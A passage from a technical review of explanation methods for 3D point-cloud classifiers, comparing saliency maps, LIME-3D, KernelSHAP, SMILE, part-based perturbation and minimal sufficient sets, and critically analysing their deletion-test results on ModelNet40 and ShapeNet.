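To test the score, Zheng and colleagues actually deleted points, so the test doesn't depend on the centre being neutral. When dropping the highest-scoring points, they recomputed the map after every five deletions. For the lowest-scoring points, they computed it only once. (The published pseudocode has the two cases the wrong way round, dropping the lowest scores where it should drop the highest.) On ModelNet40, dropping up to 200 of the 1,024 points gave these accuracies:

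| Network | Random points | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87–89% | 44.3% | 91.4% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | 58.5% | 91.1% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | 64.2% | 91.3% |

In the same test on 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned into point clouds, dropping the highest-scoring points reduced accuracy to 49.2% for PointNet, 59.5% for PointNet++ and 76.4% for DGCNN, while random dropping left all three at 94% or more. Dropping the points that supplied the most max-pooled values, tested only on PointNet, reduced accuracy to 80.0% on the digits and 58.1% on ModelNet40. With 600 points removed from each ModelNet40 shape, PointNet still classified over 80% of the shapes correctly if the points were picked at random, but almost none if they were picked using the saliency map.

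So the score clearly identifies points that matter more than random ones, but these results come from a series of maps. Deleting 200 points at five per map takes 40 maps, and every map after the first is computed on a shape that has already lost points. A user normally sees only the first map, and Zheng and colleagues found that dropping points was more effective with more rounds of recomputing.

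Zheng and colleagues compare the gains from dropping low-scoring points to those from removing noise. But the score is calculated using the correct label, so the low-scoring points are those whose removal should push the network towards the right answer. No one could choose points this way for a new scan whose label is unknown.

The highest-scoring points were usually clustered in one part, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues remark that people also mistook some of the shapes left after removal for other objects. They take this as a sign that the map identifies the parts people find important, which concerns its plausibility. If people make these mistakes too, some of the network's "errors" may be reasonable labels for what was left. When a lamp without its base looks like something else, the changed label shows that the base matters, but it doesn't show that the network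 is fragile.

### A guitar at the centre

*InfoCons* challenges the idea that the centre is neutral. When all 1,024 points were at the origin, PointNet classified the cloud as a guitar with 99.2% confidence. Zheng and colleagues had argued that points at the centre can be ignored because they are the same for every object. Such points can't help to tell objects apart, but they can still push the classifier towards one class every time.

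*InfoCons* also criticises the radius factor because it builds in the assumption that outer points matter more, so the highest scores cluster at the outer corners of the shape. The two-point example shows this effect.

The guitar result comes from a footnote about one trained PointNet, and another training run might give a different class. It also doesn't overturn Zheng and colleagues' check, because nine tenths of the points in that check stayed in place and could still supply most of the max-pooled values. Computing the saliency score doesn't move any points to the centre, because the score uses a derivative at each point's original position. The problem is likely to grow as more of the cloud moves to the centre, and it is greatest for explanations that use the all-centre cloud as their baseline.

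The effect on those explanations is an inference that *InfoCons* doesn't test. Suppose PointNet recognises a chair and a guitar with 99.9% certainty each, and we explain both with integrated gradients on the class probability, starting from this baseline. By completeness, the chair's attributions must add up to at least 0.999 − 0.008 = 0.991. The guitar's must add up to 0.999 − 0.992 = 0.007, so they are either tiny or nearly cancel out. The guitar's map would look as if its shape hardly mattered, although the network is just as certain about it.

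The Shapley values of Shen and colleagues have the same weakness, because the all-centre cloud represents a shape with no regions present. They measure outputs as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so an all-centre cloud classified as a guitar with a probability of 99.2% would score 4.8. If the network recognised a complete guitar with 95% certainty, the log-odds would be 2.9. The attributions of the guitar's regions would then add up to −1.9, so together they would seem to count against "guitar" even though the network classified it correctly. Shen and colleagues trained their networks on different data, so their all-centre cloud may favour another class, or may not favour any class as strongly.

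Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), recommend checking that a baseline has a score near zero. The all-centre cloud passes this check for "chair" but fails it for "guitar". They also warn that a low score isn't enough. A photograph of a microscope can be altered slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", but attributions that use it as a baseline may contain artefacts of that image. The all-centre cloud has a similar problem as a baseline for a chair, since it scores low for "chair" but very high for another class.

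A stricter check looks at all the classes together. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that an input which looks empty to people may still carry information for the model, and proposes using the input whose class probabilities *p*ₖ are most evenly spread. This is the input with the highest entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

In small artificial data sets where Tan knew which features determined the label, integrated gradients came closest to the truth when the entropy of the classifier's prediction for the baseline was near its maximum. With 40 classes, that maximum is 3.69. The all-centre cloud gets 99.2% for one class, so its entropy can't exceed 0.08. By this measure, it is about as far from neutral as a baseline can be.

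Tan tested the idea on images and artificial data, but the same search could adjust a point cloud's coordinates until PointNet's probabilities were as close to equal as possible. The resulting cloud might still not be empty in any useful sense. Probabilities can also be nearly equal when strong evidence for several classes cancels out, and the cloud may be unlike any shape in the training data.

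## Surrogate models fitted around one shape

LIME avoids the search for an empty baseline, because it never has to classify a shape with everything removed. It needs only the classifier's scores for many altered versions of one shape, so it also works on classifiers without gradients, such as those built from decision trees. Tan and Kotthaus presented LIME-3D, a version for point clouds, at the computer vision conference WACV in January 2022.

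### From points to coefficients

LIME-3D explains one shape in five steps:

1. Farthest point sampling, which PointNet++ also uses to choose its centres, picks starting centres spread over the whole shape.
2. K-means clustering groups the points around these centres. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats. The final groups are the superpoints.
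3. The program discards the points of some randomly chosen superpoints, runs the classifier on the rest and records the class score. It does this many times.
4. A kernel gives each altered shape a weight, which is larger when fewer superpoints are missing.
5. A weighted linear regression finds the coefficients that best predict the scores from the superpoints present. Each coefficient is the attribution of one superpoint, and all the points in it take the same colour.

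If *z*ᵢ is 1 when superpoint *i* is present and 0 when it is missing, the regression minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(z)-\phi_0-\sum_i \phi_i z_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\sqrt{e^{-d^2/w^2}}$$

Here *f*(*z*) is the class score, *d* is the distance between the altered shape and the original, and *w* is the width of the kernel, which Tan and Kotthaus set to 0.25. Each superpoint has one coefficient, so there are no per-axis scores to add up. Tan and Kotthaus's paper was unclear about this, but *Evaluable Explainability and Applications to 3D Vision* (Tan, 2025) limits the summing rule to methods that score each axis separately.

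The kernel is meant to make the surrogate local, but it has little effect when there are many superpoints. *GLIME* (2023) describes LIME's regression with every combination of regions equally likely, so a typical sample lacks about half of them. With 128 superpoints, 95% of such samples keep between 53 and 75. According to *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024), LIME measures *d* as a cosine distance, which would give these samples weights between about 0.36 and 0.64. The surrogate therefore mostly reflects how the classifier treats shapes with half their points missing, and much less how it responds to slight changes to the original.

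### A chair with three parts

Suppose a chair has three superpoints: the seat, the back and the legs. The score for "chair" is the sum of 2 if the legs are present and 6 if the seat and back are both present. Either the seat or the back without the other adds nothing. An empty shape leaves nothing to classify, but scoring it 0 keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Parts present | Score | Surrogate's prediction |
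|---|---|---|
| Seat, back, legs | 8 | 6.5 |
| Seat, back | 6 | 4.5 |
| Seat, legs | 2 | 3.5 |
| Back, legs | 2 | 3.5 |
| Seat | 0 | 1.5 |
| Back | 0 | 1.5 |
| Legs | 2 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | −1.5 |

If all eight rows count equally, a part's coefficient is the average score with the part minus the average score without it. For the seat, that is (8 + 6 + 2 + 0)/4 − (2 + 0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 4 − 1 = 3. The back also gets 3, and the legs get 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. A constant of −1.5 makes the average prediction equal the average score:

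$$g=-1.5+3\,z_{\text{seat}}+3\,z_{\text{back}}+2\,z_{\text{legs}}$$

Every prediction is off by 1.5. R², the usual measure of fit, is 0.71 here, meaning the surrogate accounts for 71% of the variation in the scores.

The heat map would show the seat and the back in the same strong red and the legs in a paler one. That ranking is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the seat and the back matter only together. A classifier that added 3 points for a seat and 3 for a back would get the same three coefficients. Removing the back from the chair would lower that classifier's score by only 3 points, but it lowers this one's by 6.

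Weighting helps only in part, because no kernel can make a linear model describe this classifier correctly. For three parts, LIME-3D's kernel gives weights of roughly 1 for the complete chair, ¾ with one part missing, ¼ with two missing and 0 for the empty case. These weights raise the coefficients for the seat and the back to about 4.6 each, and the coefficient for the legs is 2.1. A much narrower kernel would push the three coefficients towards 6, 6 and 2, which are the drops in score when each part alone is removed from the complete chair. But those add up to 14, and the complete chair scores only 8.

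### Choosing the number of superpoints

Tan and Kotthaus recommend 128 superpoints and 1,000 samples for a shape of 1,024 points. They compared four superpoint counts on PointNet, using 1,000 samples for each. The adjusted R² in the last column corrects for the number of coefficients, because adding coefficients to a regression improves its fit even by chance.

| Superpoints | Average points in each | R² | Adjusted R² |
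|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 0.239 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.249 | 0.198 |
| 128 | 8 | 0.345 | 0.249 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.883 | undefined |

The last row shows the best fit, but it is the least meaningful because, with 1,024 superpoints, the regression has more unknown coefficients than samples and could fit a list of random numbers almost as well. The fit probably falls short of a perfect 1 because LIME usually penalises large coefficients, as the formula in *GLIME* does. The maps for 20, 64 and 128 superpoints broadly agreed with one another, but the map for 1,024 did not, which Tan and Kotthaus attribute to too few samples. They still write that more superpoints "dramatically" improve the surrogate's fit, but the adjusted figure barely changes across the three settings where it is defined.

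Large superpoints have a different problem, called neutralisation, because they can contain both points that support the class and points that oppose it. If some of the 51 points in one superpoint raise the score by 2.0 in total and the rest lower it by 1.8, the coefficient is about 0.2 and the whole superpoint looks unimportant. Smaller superpoints separate the two groups, but they need more samples.

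The average squared error also fell, from 3.02 with 20 superpoints to 0.078 with 128, mostly because the scores varied less. Together with R², these errors imply that the standard deviation of the scores fell from about 2.0 to about 0.35. Removing half of 128 small groups at random thins out the shape fairly evenly, and PointNet is robust to such thinning. Even a surrogate that always predicted the same score would have had a smaller error with 128 superpoints than with 20.

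Scores that hardly vary may also make the explanation worse. For photographs, *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that LIME explains poorly when few of the altered pictures have scores in some part of the range. Nobody seems to have checked this for point clouds.

### A third of the variation

At the recommended setting, the surrogate explains about a third of the variation in the scores used to fit it. Some of that is chance, because fitting 128 coefficients to 1,000 samples of pure noise would give an R² of about 0.13. The adjusted R², which corrects for this, is 0.249, so the true share is probably closer to a quarter.

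More samples would not fix this poor fit. With 64 superpoints, Tan and Kotthaus found that R² fell from 0.389 at 100 samples to 0.249 at 1,000 and 0.209 at 10,000, while adjusted R² rose from −0.728 to 0.204. The two nearly agree at 10,000 samples, so a linear model explains about a fifth of the variation in PointNet's output on these altered shapes. The rest must come from parts that work together, like the seat and the back, or that can replace one another. Farthest point sampling and discarding also made little difference to the fit, with an R² of 0.346 for the full method and 0.338 for plain LIME, which uses neither.

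When R² is low, each coefficient still estimates the average effect of a superpoint over many half-complete shapes, and a ranking by average effect can be useful. But the surrogate approximates the classifier poorly, so it can't reliably predict what would happen if two particular parts disappeared.

The coefficients are also noisy. A typical coefficient is about 0.03, with a sampling error of about 0.02, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. Many of the paler superpoints could therefore change colour in another run with different random samples. Tan found that LIME's maps for photographs of digits split into 50 regions improved quickly up to about 100 samples and more slowly after that, but 128 superpoints need more samples than 50 regions.

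LIME is also less independent of gradient methods than it looks. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each region. This result is for images and may not fully apply to point clouds, because discarding a point is not a gradual change like darkening a pixel. If it does apply, agreement between LIME-3D and integrated gradients is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods.

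### KernelSHAP's weights

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model with different weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Lundberg and Lee introduced the method, describes it as linear LIME plus Shapley values. For *M* superpoints, of which |*z*| are present, the weight is

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

For the invented chair, KernelSHAP assigns 3 to the seat, 3 to the back and 2 to the legs, with a constant of 0. These values add up to exactly 8, the complete chair's score. KernelSHAP splits the joint contribution of the seat and back evenly between them but, like LIME, can't show that the contribution was joint.

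On PointNet, Tan and Kotthaus found that KernelSHAP had a negative flipping score, while LIME-3D had a positive one. They attribute this to the kernel, which gives high weights to shapes with only a few superpoints left. With 128 superpoints, about 30% of the total weight goes to shapes that keep 12 or fewer superpoints, which contain fewer than 100 points on average. PointNet was trained on complete objects, so its scores for such fragments may have little to do with how it recognises a whole object.

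This is plausible, but the formula is symmetric, so another 30% of the weight goes to shapes that have lost 12 superpoints or fewer. PointNet's score hardly changes for these shapes, and each sample therefore gives little information about any one superpoint. Most of LIME's samples lie between the two extremes, where the scores may vary enough to be informative without the shape breaking up.

The completely empty shape also causes difficulty. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the empty and complete shapes have infinite weight, so the surrogate has to match the scores of both exactly. If the program discards points, the empty shape has none to classify, and if it moves them to the centre instead, the result is the kind of cloud that one PointNet classified as a guitar.

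Tan and Kotthaus did not test their explanation, which they could have done by leaving out the nearly empty shapes and refitting the model. Too few samples could also be responsible. Ahmadi and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's maps became inconsistent as they increased the number of superpoints, and suggested that it needs more samples. The kernel does not do badly everywhere. On handwritten digits, Tan found that LIME and KernelSHAP tied on a measure of how well a second network could learn the patterns in their maps.

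### SMILE and the meaning of distance

LIME's distance depends only on how many superpoints are missing. It treats the loss of a flat patch in the middle of a wing like the loss of the wing's tip, although the second changes the shape more. SMILE, which Ahmadi and colleagues adapted to point clouds, compares the coordinates of the points instead. One version uses the Wasserstein distance, which for a single coordinate is the area between two cumulative distributions:

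$$WD=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big|F_1(x)-F_2(x)\big|\,dx$$

*F*₁(*x*) is the share of points in the original shape with a coordinate of at most *x*, and *F*₂(*x*) is the corresponding share in the altered shape. The program adds the distances for the three axes and turns the total into a weight. Two other versions use the Anderson-Darling and Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances, which also compare distributions.

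The idea is sensible, but it made almost no difference on the one airplane used for the comparison. SMILE and LIME highlighted the same superpoints. With 128 superpoints, R² was 0.285 for LIME and at most 0.288 for SMILE. With 32, it was 0.529 for LIME and at most 0.539 for SMILE. This is what one would expect if the kernel has little influence.

Ahmadi and colleagues favour the Anderson-Darling version of SMILE because its average prediction nearly equals the classifier's average score and because the kernel width hardly affects it. However, their figures suggest that it may have both properties only because it is equivalent to LIME without a kernel. With 64 and with 128 superpoints, the weighted squared error is exactly one hundred-millionth of the unweighted one, which would happen if every altered shape had the same tiny weight. Equal weights give the same fit as an ordinary unweighted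 regression, which always matches the average score and has no kernel width to adjust.

They also tested whether noise changes the maps. They added a ball of 30 points to the airplane at random places and compared the most important superpoints before and after, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of superpoints in both sets by the number in either. Two sets of six with five in common score 5/7, or 0.71. Over ten trials, the average was 0.78 for both LIME and SMILE, so SMILE was again no better than LIME. In some trials the ball itself became the most important feature. The paper treats this as instability, but if the ball changed PointNet's score, a faithful map should highlight it.

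### Parts that people can name

K-means doesn't take an object's parts into account, so a superpoint on a chair may include a piece of the seat and a piece of the back. In *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025) replaced the clusters with named parts. To divide shapes into these parts, they trained 16 networks, one for each category in a ShapeNet subset of about 16,000 objects. Each object has two to six kinds of part.

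With so few parts, they don't need a surrogate. For each part, they run the classifier once without it and once with only that part, and compare the class score *P* with the score for the complete shape:

$$S_{\text{absence}}=|P(a)-P(a')|,\qquad S_{\text{presence}}=-|P(a)-P(a'')|$$

where *a* is the complete shape, *a*′ the shape without the part and *a*″ the part alone. For the invented chair, the absence scores are 6 for the seat, 6 for the back and 2 for the legs. The presence scores are −8, −8 and −6, which puts the legs first. Someone who saw both maps could work out that the seat and the back depend on other parts, which LIME's coefficients conceal. The absolute values do have a cost, because a part that counts against the class can look just as important as one that supports it.

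Mulawade and colleagues also move the removed points onto a random point of the remaining shape instead of to the centre, because a pile at the centre can look like an extra feature. PointNet's max-pooling ignores copies of a point that is already there, so for PointNet the method is equivalent to discarding the points, and the choice of random point cannot change the output. The output did stay the same when they tried different random points, which they took as support for their intuition.

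They argue that clustering is unreliable because the maps change with the number of clusters. With three clusters, the most important region of a chair was the top, while with twelve it was a front corner of the seat and the bottom of one leg. But these answers could both be correct, because removing a third of a chair is a different experiment from removing a twelfth.

When shapes were divided into named parts, the wings had the highest absence scores on four airplanes with two engines each, while the fuselage had the highest on four airplanes with four engines each. Mulawade and colleagues suggest that when the wings are removed from a four-engine airplane, the remaining engines still show where the wings were. Removing the wings and engines together would test this. They also separated parts that share a name, such as the two wheels of a motorbike, and found that the front wheel mattered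 more than the rear one.

The method depends on the segmentation networks, which were only 65% to 80% accurate. It also uses the classifier's answer to choose the segmentation network, so if the classifier mistakes a chair for a table, the program divides the chair into table parts unless a person intervenes. Named parts make a map easy to read whether or not the classifier uses those parts, so they improve the map's plausibility more than its faithfulness.

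### The smallest set that keeps the prediction

MiSS, which Xing and Lagniez published in July 2026, drops attributions altogether. It looks for a small set of superpoints that is enough to preserve the prediction when patches from other objects replace everything else. A set *C* is a minimal sufficient set for the predicted class *y* if

$$\Pr\big[f(\tilde P_C)=y\big]\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\big[f(\tilde P_{C'})=y\big]<\tau\ \text{ for every }C'\subsetneq C$$

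Here *P̃*_C is the shape with the superpoints in *C* kept and the others replaced at random, and τ is 0.85. If the invented classifier outputs "chair" whenever the score is at least 5, and the replacements add nothing to the score, MiSS returns the seat and the back. It therefore captures the joint effect that a linear surrogate misses.

Xing and Lagniez form the superpoints with k-means on the coordinates and the local curvature. They use 16 for ModelNet40, with at most six in a set, and 40 for ShapeNet, with at most five. That leaves 14,892 possible sets for a ModelNet40 shape and about 760,000 for a ShapeNet shape, too many to test one by one. The search works like this:

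1. Test every superpoint on its own.
2. Fit a linear surrogate to all the results so far, to estimate how much each superpoint helps to keep the prediction.
3. Use a MaxSAT solver to propose a set. Such a solver takes some rules that it must obey and others that it may break at a cost. Here every superpoint in the set has a cost, which is lower if the surrogate rates it highly.
4. Test the proposed set. If it fails, rule out the set and everything contained in it. If it passes, record it and accept only smaller sets from then on.
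5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no candidates remain or 60 seconds have passed.

This method also uses a linear surrogate, but a poor fit matters less here because it slows the search without changing whether a set passes the test.

To test a set, the program makes 100 versions of the shape with different random patches and counts how often the prediction stays the same. It then calculates upper and lower bounds for the true probability that the prediction stays the same. If the lower bound is above 0.85, the set passes, and if the upper bound is below 0.85, it fails. Otherwise the program runs another 100 versions, up to 500 in total. If the result is still undecided, it uses the observed share instead of the bounds. The 5% allowance for error applies to each test, but a search makes many tests and keeps the smallest set that passed, so some of the sets it returns will have passed by luck.

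Ruling out every subset of a failed set assumes monotonicity, meaning that adding superpoints never makes a sufficient set insufficient. This can be false. Suppose the seat and back are enough for "chair", but adding a patch of floor next to them makes the classifier predict "table". If the search tests all three together first and they fail, it also rules out the seat and back without testing them. Zheng and colleagues raised PointNet's accuracy by removing points with low scores, so shapes can contain evidence against the right class. The returned set is guaranteed to be the smallest possible only if monotonicity holds and the search finishes in time.

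### Results on ModelNet40 and ShapeNet

Xing and Lagniez compared MiSS with four methods that explain predictions by if-then rules. The best known is Anchors, which builds a rule by adding one condition at a time. Precision is the share of random replacements that leave the prediction unchanged. Times are in seconds per shape.

| Data and network | Method | Precision | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
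| ModelNet40, PointNet | MiSS | 90.2% | 32.1% | 20.0 |
| | MiSS, first set found | 91.4% | 31.8% | 10.1 |
| | Anchors | 83.3% | 36.8% | 5.9 |
| ModelNet40, PointMLP | MiSS | 87.0% | 14.9% | 39.0 |
| | MiSS, first set found | 86.9% | 14.6% | 22.7 |
| | Anchors | 58.6% | 35.2% | 52.9 |
| ShapeNet, PointNet | MiSS | 97.2% | 46.3% | 20.9 |
| | MiSS, first set found | 97.4% | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| | Anchors | 95.8% | 48.9% | 8.3 |
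| ShapeNet, PointMLP | MiSS | 95.0% | 45.2% | 36.1 |
| | MiSS, first set found | 95.3% | 45.1% | 4.1 |
| | Anchors | 93.8% | 50.1% | 20.2 |

MiSS has clearly higher precision than the other methods compared on ModelNet40, especially for PointMLP, a more recent network than PointNet. But MiSS tests for precision during its search, which partly explains the high figure. The comparison also leaves out LIME-3D. The first set that passes the precision test is about as good as the final one, and raising the time limit from 30 to 240 seconds brought little improvement.

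Coverage is the share of random selections of superpoints that contain the explanation's whole set, so it measures how small the set is, not how much of the object it covers. In the published settings, each superpoint has an even chance of being selected, so a set of one has a coverage of 50%, a set of two 25% and a set of three 12.5%. An average of 46% for PointNet on ShapeNet therefore means that at least about 85% of the sets contain a single superpoint.

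This strange result would mean that PointNet usually recognises an object from one fortieth of its superpoints, with patches from other objects replacing the rest. The more likely explanation is that the replacement patches preserve too much of the object's outline.

A simple check would be to replace every superpoint and measure how often the prediction stays the same. The published algorithm omits this check because it treats the empty set as insufficient without running the classifier. If the prediction stays the same with every superpoint replaced, MiSS can still return one superpoint as a sufficient reason. The ModelNet40 results for PointMLP are more informative, since an average coverage of 15% suggests that two or three superpoints are typically needed.

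### Seconds per shape

Published times for LIME-3D differ by a factor of about 100:

| Source | Setting | Seconds per shape |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Kotthaus | 1,000 samples | 5.6 |
| *InfoCons* | 1,000 samples, DGCNN | 4.5 |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | 1,000 samples, desktop processor | 16.8 |
| Levi and Gilboa | 128 superpoints | 50 |
| Levi and Gilboa | 1,024 superpoints | 0.5 to 0.75 |

The first three timings are compatible, given the different hardware. The last two are odd, because Tan and Kotthaus report that the time depends on the number of samples, not the number of superpoints. They measured 1.05 seconds for 100 samples and 59 seconds for 10,000, and *InfoCons* reports 0.54 seconds for 100. Levi and Gilboa don't state how many samples they used, but their times would make sense if they took about 10,000 with 128 superpoints and about 100 with 1,024. In that case, the second setting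 would have had ten times as many coefficients as samples, which would help explain why its maps did little better than random maps in their deletion test.

SMILE took between 17.1 and 18.8 seconds on the same processor as Ahmadi and colleagues' LIME. Ahmadi and colleagues also found that with 32 superpoints the maps stopped changing after about 750 samples, so a quarter of that time could be saved. Mulawade and colleagues report no times, but for objects with up to six parts, an absence map takes at most seven runs of the classifier and one of the segmentation network. It is therefore the only method in this group that could plausibly be fast enough for a moving robot.

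## Results of deletion tests

Deletion tests are the usual way to check whether a heat map correctly shows what a classifier used. They remove parts of the shape in the order the map ranks them and record how quickly the classifier fails. Most published deletion tests on point clouds come from papers that introduce a new explanation method, and the new method usually scores best.

### From a curve to a number

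Suppose a network classifies 90% of a set of shapes correctly. Accuracy falls to 60% when we delete the quarter of each shape's points that a map ranks highest, to 30% when we delete the top half, to 10% when we delete the top three quarters, and to 2.5%, the guessing rate for 40 classes, when we delete every point. These figures form a deletion curve. A worse map might give 85%, 70% and 40% before reaching 2.5%.

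The area under the curve, which is its average height, reduces each test to one number. Here it is 36.6% for the better map and 60.3% for the worse one, so lower is better. Some researchers instead record the class score or how far it fell, and a larger fall is better.

Deleting the lowest-ranked points first should keep accuracy high for as long as possible. The preservation test, which keeps only the top-ranked points, uses the same altered shapes, because keeping the top 30% means deleting the bottom 70%. Its curve is therefore the lowest-first deletion curve read backwards.

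Highest-first deletion tests whether the network can recognise a shape without the top-ranked parts, and preservation tests whether those parts alone are enough. A map can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a chair might have two parts that are each enough for recognition, and a map might rank one first and the other last. The map would get the best possible preservation result, because the first part alone is enough, but the worst possible deletion result, because the network would recognise the chair until the last part was removed.

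An average can also hide differences at the start of the curve, which matters most to readers because they look mainly at the reddest points. On PointNet++, Tayyub and colleagues found that the PC saliency map did slightly more damage than APE at first, although APE had the better area under the curve overall. *InfoCons* similarly concedes that the PC saliency map may do more damage than its own method when only a few points are deleted.

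### Five comparisons

The five comparisons below cover most of the methods described so far. Four come from papers that propose a method. The fifth comes from *A Cross-Domain Benchmark of Intrinsic and Post Hoc Explainability* (*Journal of Imaging*, 2026), which proposes no new method but applies four standard ones to a voxel network, a point network and a classifier of chest scans.

| Source | Network | Measure | Results, best first |
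|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Kotthaus | PointNet | Flipping score at 15% (higher is better) | LIME-3D 0.622, integrated gradients 0.484, KernelSHAP −0.205, gradients −0.574, guided backpropagation −0.741 |
| Tayyub and colleagues | PointNet | Area (lower is better) | APE 0.53, PC saliency map 0.89, gradients 0.90 |
| | PointNet++ | | APE 0.68, gradients 0.70, PC saliency map 0.80 |
| | DGCNN | | APE 0.82, gradients 0.93, PC saliency map 0.93 |
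| Levi and Gilboa | PointNet | Area in % (lower is better) | FBI 39.20, LIME-3D 50.68, integrated gradients 59.51, gradients 61.95, critical points 64.08, random 68.65 |
| | DGCNN | | LIME-3D 34.80, FBI 41.05, integrated gradients 41.38, gradients 50.64, critical points 51.66, random 55.60 |
| *InfoCons* | DGCNN | Accuracy after losing 500 of 1,024 points (lower is better) | LIME-3D 45.22%, InfoCons 63.70% (20 rounds), FBI 75.08%, PC saliency map 79.86% (20 rounds) or 89.87% (one round) |
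| *A Cross-Domain Benchmark of Intrinsic and Post Hoc Explainability* | VoxNet | Average fall in confidence (higher is better) | Integrated gradients 0.755, occlusion 0.738, gradients 0.687, Grad-CAM 0.418 |
| | PointNet++ | | Integrated gradients 0.633, gradients 0.628, Grad-CAM 0.622, occlusion 0.593 |

Figures are comparable only if they come from the same test on the same network. For example, Levi and Gilboa removed 10% to 90% of the points from all 2,468 test shapes in ModelNet40, while Tayyub and colleagues used a set of 16 everyday categories and a small collection of mechanical flanges.

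### What the flipping score measures

Tan and Kotthaus used 1,000 ModelNet40 shapes. For each shape they delete points in three ways: the most positive first, the most negative first, and at random. This gives three series of class scores, *S*ᵖᵒˢ, *S*ⁿᵉᵍ and *S*ʳᵈᵐ. They subtract the random series from the other two, calculate the correlation ρ between the results, reverse its sign and average over the *n* shapes:

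$$\bar p=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho\big(S^{pos}_j-S^{rdm}_j,\;S^{neg}_j-S^{rdm}_j\big)$$

Suppose random deletion gives scores of 9.8, 9.6 and 9.4, deleting positive points gives 8.8, 7.6 and 6.4, and deleting negative points gives 10.3, 10.6 and 10.9. The differences from random are −1, −2 and −3 for the positive points and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the negative points. The first series falls in proportion to the second's rise, so their correlation is −1 and the flipping score is 1, the best possible.

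The result doesn't depend on the size of the effect. It would still be 1 if deleting the negative points had raised the score by thousandths instead of halves.

The formula also gives a map with every sign wrong the same score as one with every sign right, because swapping red and blue on a heat map exchanges *S*ᵖᵒˢ and *S*ⁿᵉᵍ without changing the correlation between them. Tan and Kotthaus's curves rule out reversed signs for LIME-3D and integrated gradients, the two methods with positive scores. For both, deleting positive points made the class score fall quickly, and deleting negative ones tended to raise it.

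Negative flipping scores are easy to misread because a random map would not score zero. Both differences subtract the same random series, so they share its fluctuations. If the three series are independent and each has variance *v*, each difference has variance 2*v* and their covariance is *v*. Their correlation is then *v*/(2*v*) = 0.5, which gives a flipping score of about −0.5.

By this rough calculation, plain gradients (−0.574) did about as well as chance, and KernelSHAP (−0.205) did somewhat better. Guided backpropagation (−0.741) did worse than chance, which means that deleting its positive or negative points had similar effects on the score. This could happen if the method found important points but didn't identify which of them supported the class. That failure greatly lowers the flipping score but might not show up in an ordinary highest-first test.

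The top three methods ranked in the same order when Tan and Kotthaus removed 30% or 50% of the points, but the scores fell. LIME-3D dropped from 0.622 to 0.372 and integrated gradients from 0.484 to 0.236. At 50%, guided backpropagation (−0.623) overtook plain gradients (−0.672).

Little of LIME-3D's lead comes from its adaptations for point clouds, since plain LIME scored 0.598 at 15%. Using ten times as many samples raised the score by less than 0.1.

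### Highest first and lowest first

On PointNet, APE's area was 0.53, compared with 0.90 for gradients and 0.89 for the PC saliency map, which is one of the widest gaps in the table. Tayyub and colleagues calculated each map once and used it for the whole test, so APE didn't benefit from recalculating its map as the test went on. It does reclassify many altered shapes to make that map, though.

They didn't include random deletion, which makes the areas harder to interpret. An area of 0.90 could mean that a map is useless or that PointNet copes well with missing points. Their lowest-first results help to separate these possibilities, because a map with no information should give the same area in both directions. Subtracting the highest-first area from the lowest-first one gives:

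| Network | Gradients | PC saliency map | APE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| PointNet++ | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| DGCNN | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

On PointNet, deleting the points that gradients ranked highest first had almost the same effect as deleting the lowest-ranked points first. APE clearly separated important points from unimportant ones on both PointNet and DGCNN.

On PointNet++, by contrast, gradients separated the points better overall. APE beat gradients by only 0.02 when the highest-ranked points were deleted first and lost by 0.10 when the lowest-ranked were deleted first (0.85 against 0.95). Tayyub and colleagues discounted this result because the gradient maps showed no meaningful colouring. That objection concerns the maps' plausibility, so it doesn't invalidate a result about how deleting points affects the network.

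APE did not have the best lowest-first area outright on any of the three networks. It tied with the other two methods at 0.96 on DGCNN, and all three were within 0.01 of each other on PointNet.

### FBI and LIME-3D change places

Levi and Gilboa include random deletion as a baseline, and every method they tested beat it on every network, though some only barely. On PointNet, critical points improved on random order by 4.6 percentage points and gradients by 6.7, compared with 18.0 for LIME-3D and 29.5 for FBI.

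The results for RPC and GDANet resemble those for PointNet. FBI came first with areas of 43.57 and 40.00, LIME-3D second with 47.22 and 43.52, and integrated gradients third with 56.63 and 48.65. On DGCNN, LIME-3D beat FBI by more than six points, and FBI was only 0.33 ahead of integrated gradients. When Levi and Gilboa tried other norms in place of a simple sum of features, which gave large features more weight, FBI improved on DGCNN and GDANet but not on PointNet or RPC. They kept the simple sum for all four networks.

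LIME-3D's ranking depends just as much on its settings. With 1,024 superpoints, one for each point, its area on PointNet was 63.67, close to that of critical points. On DGCNN its area was 52.97, worse than every alternative except random deletion.

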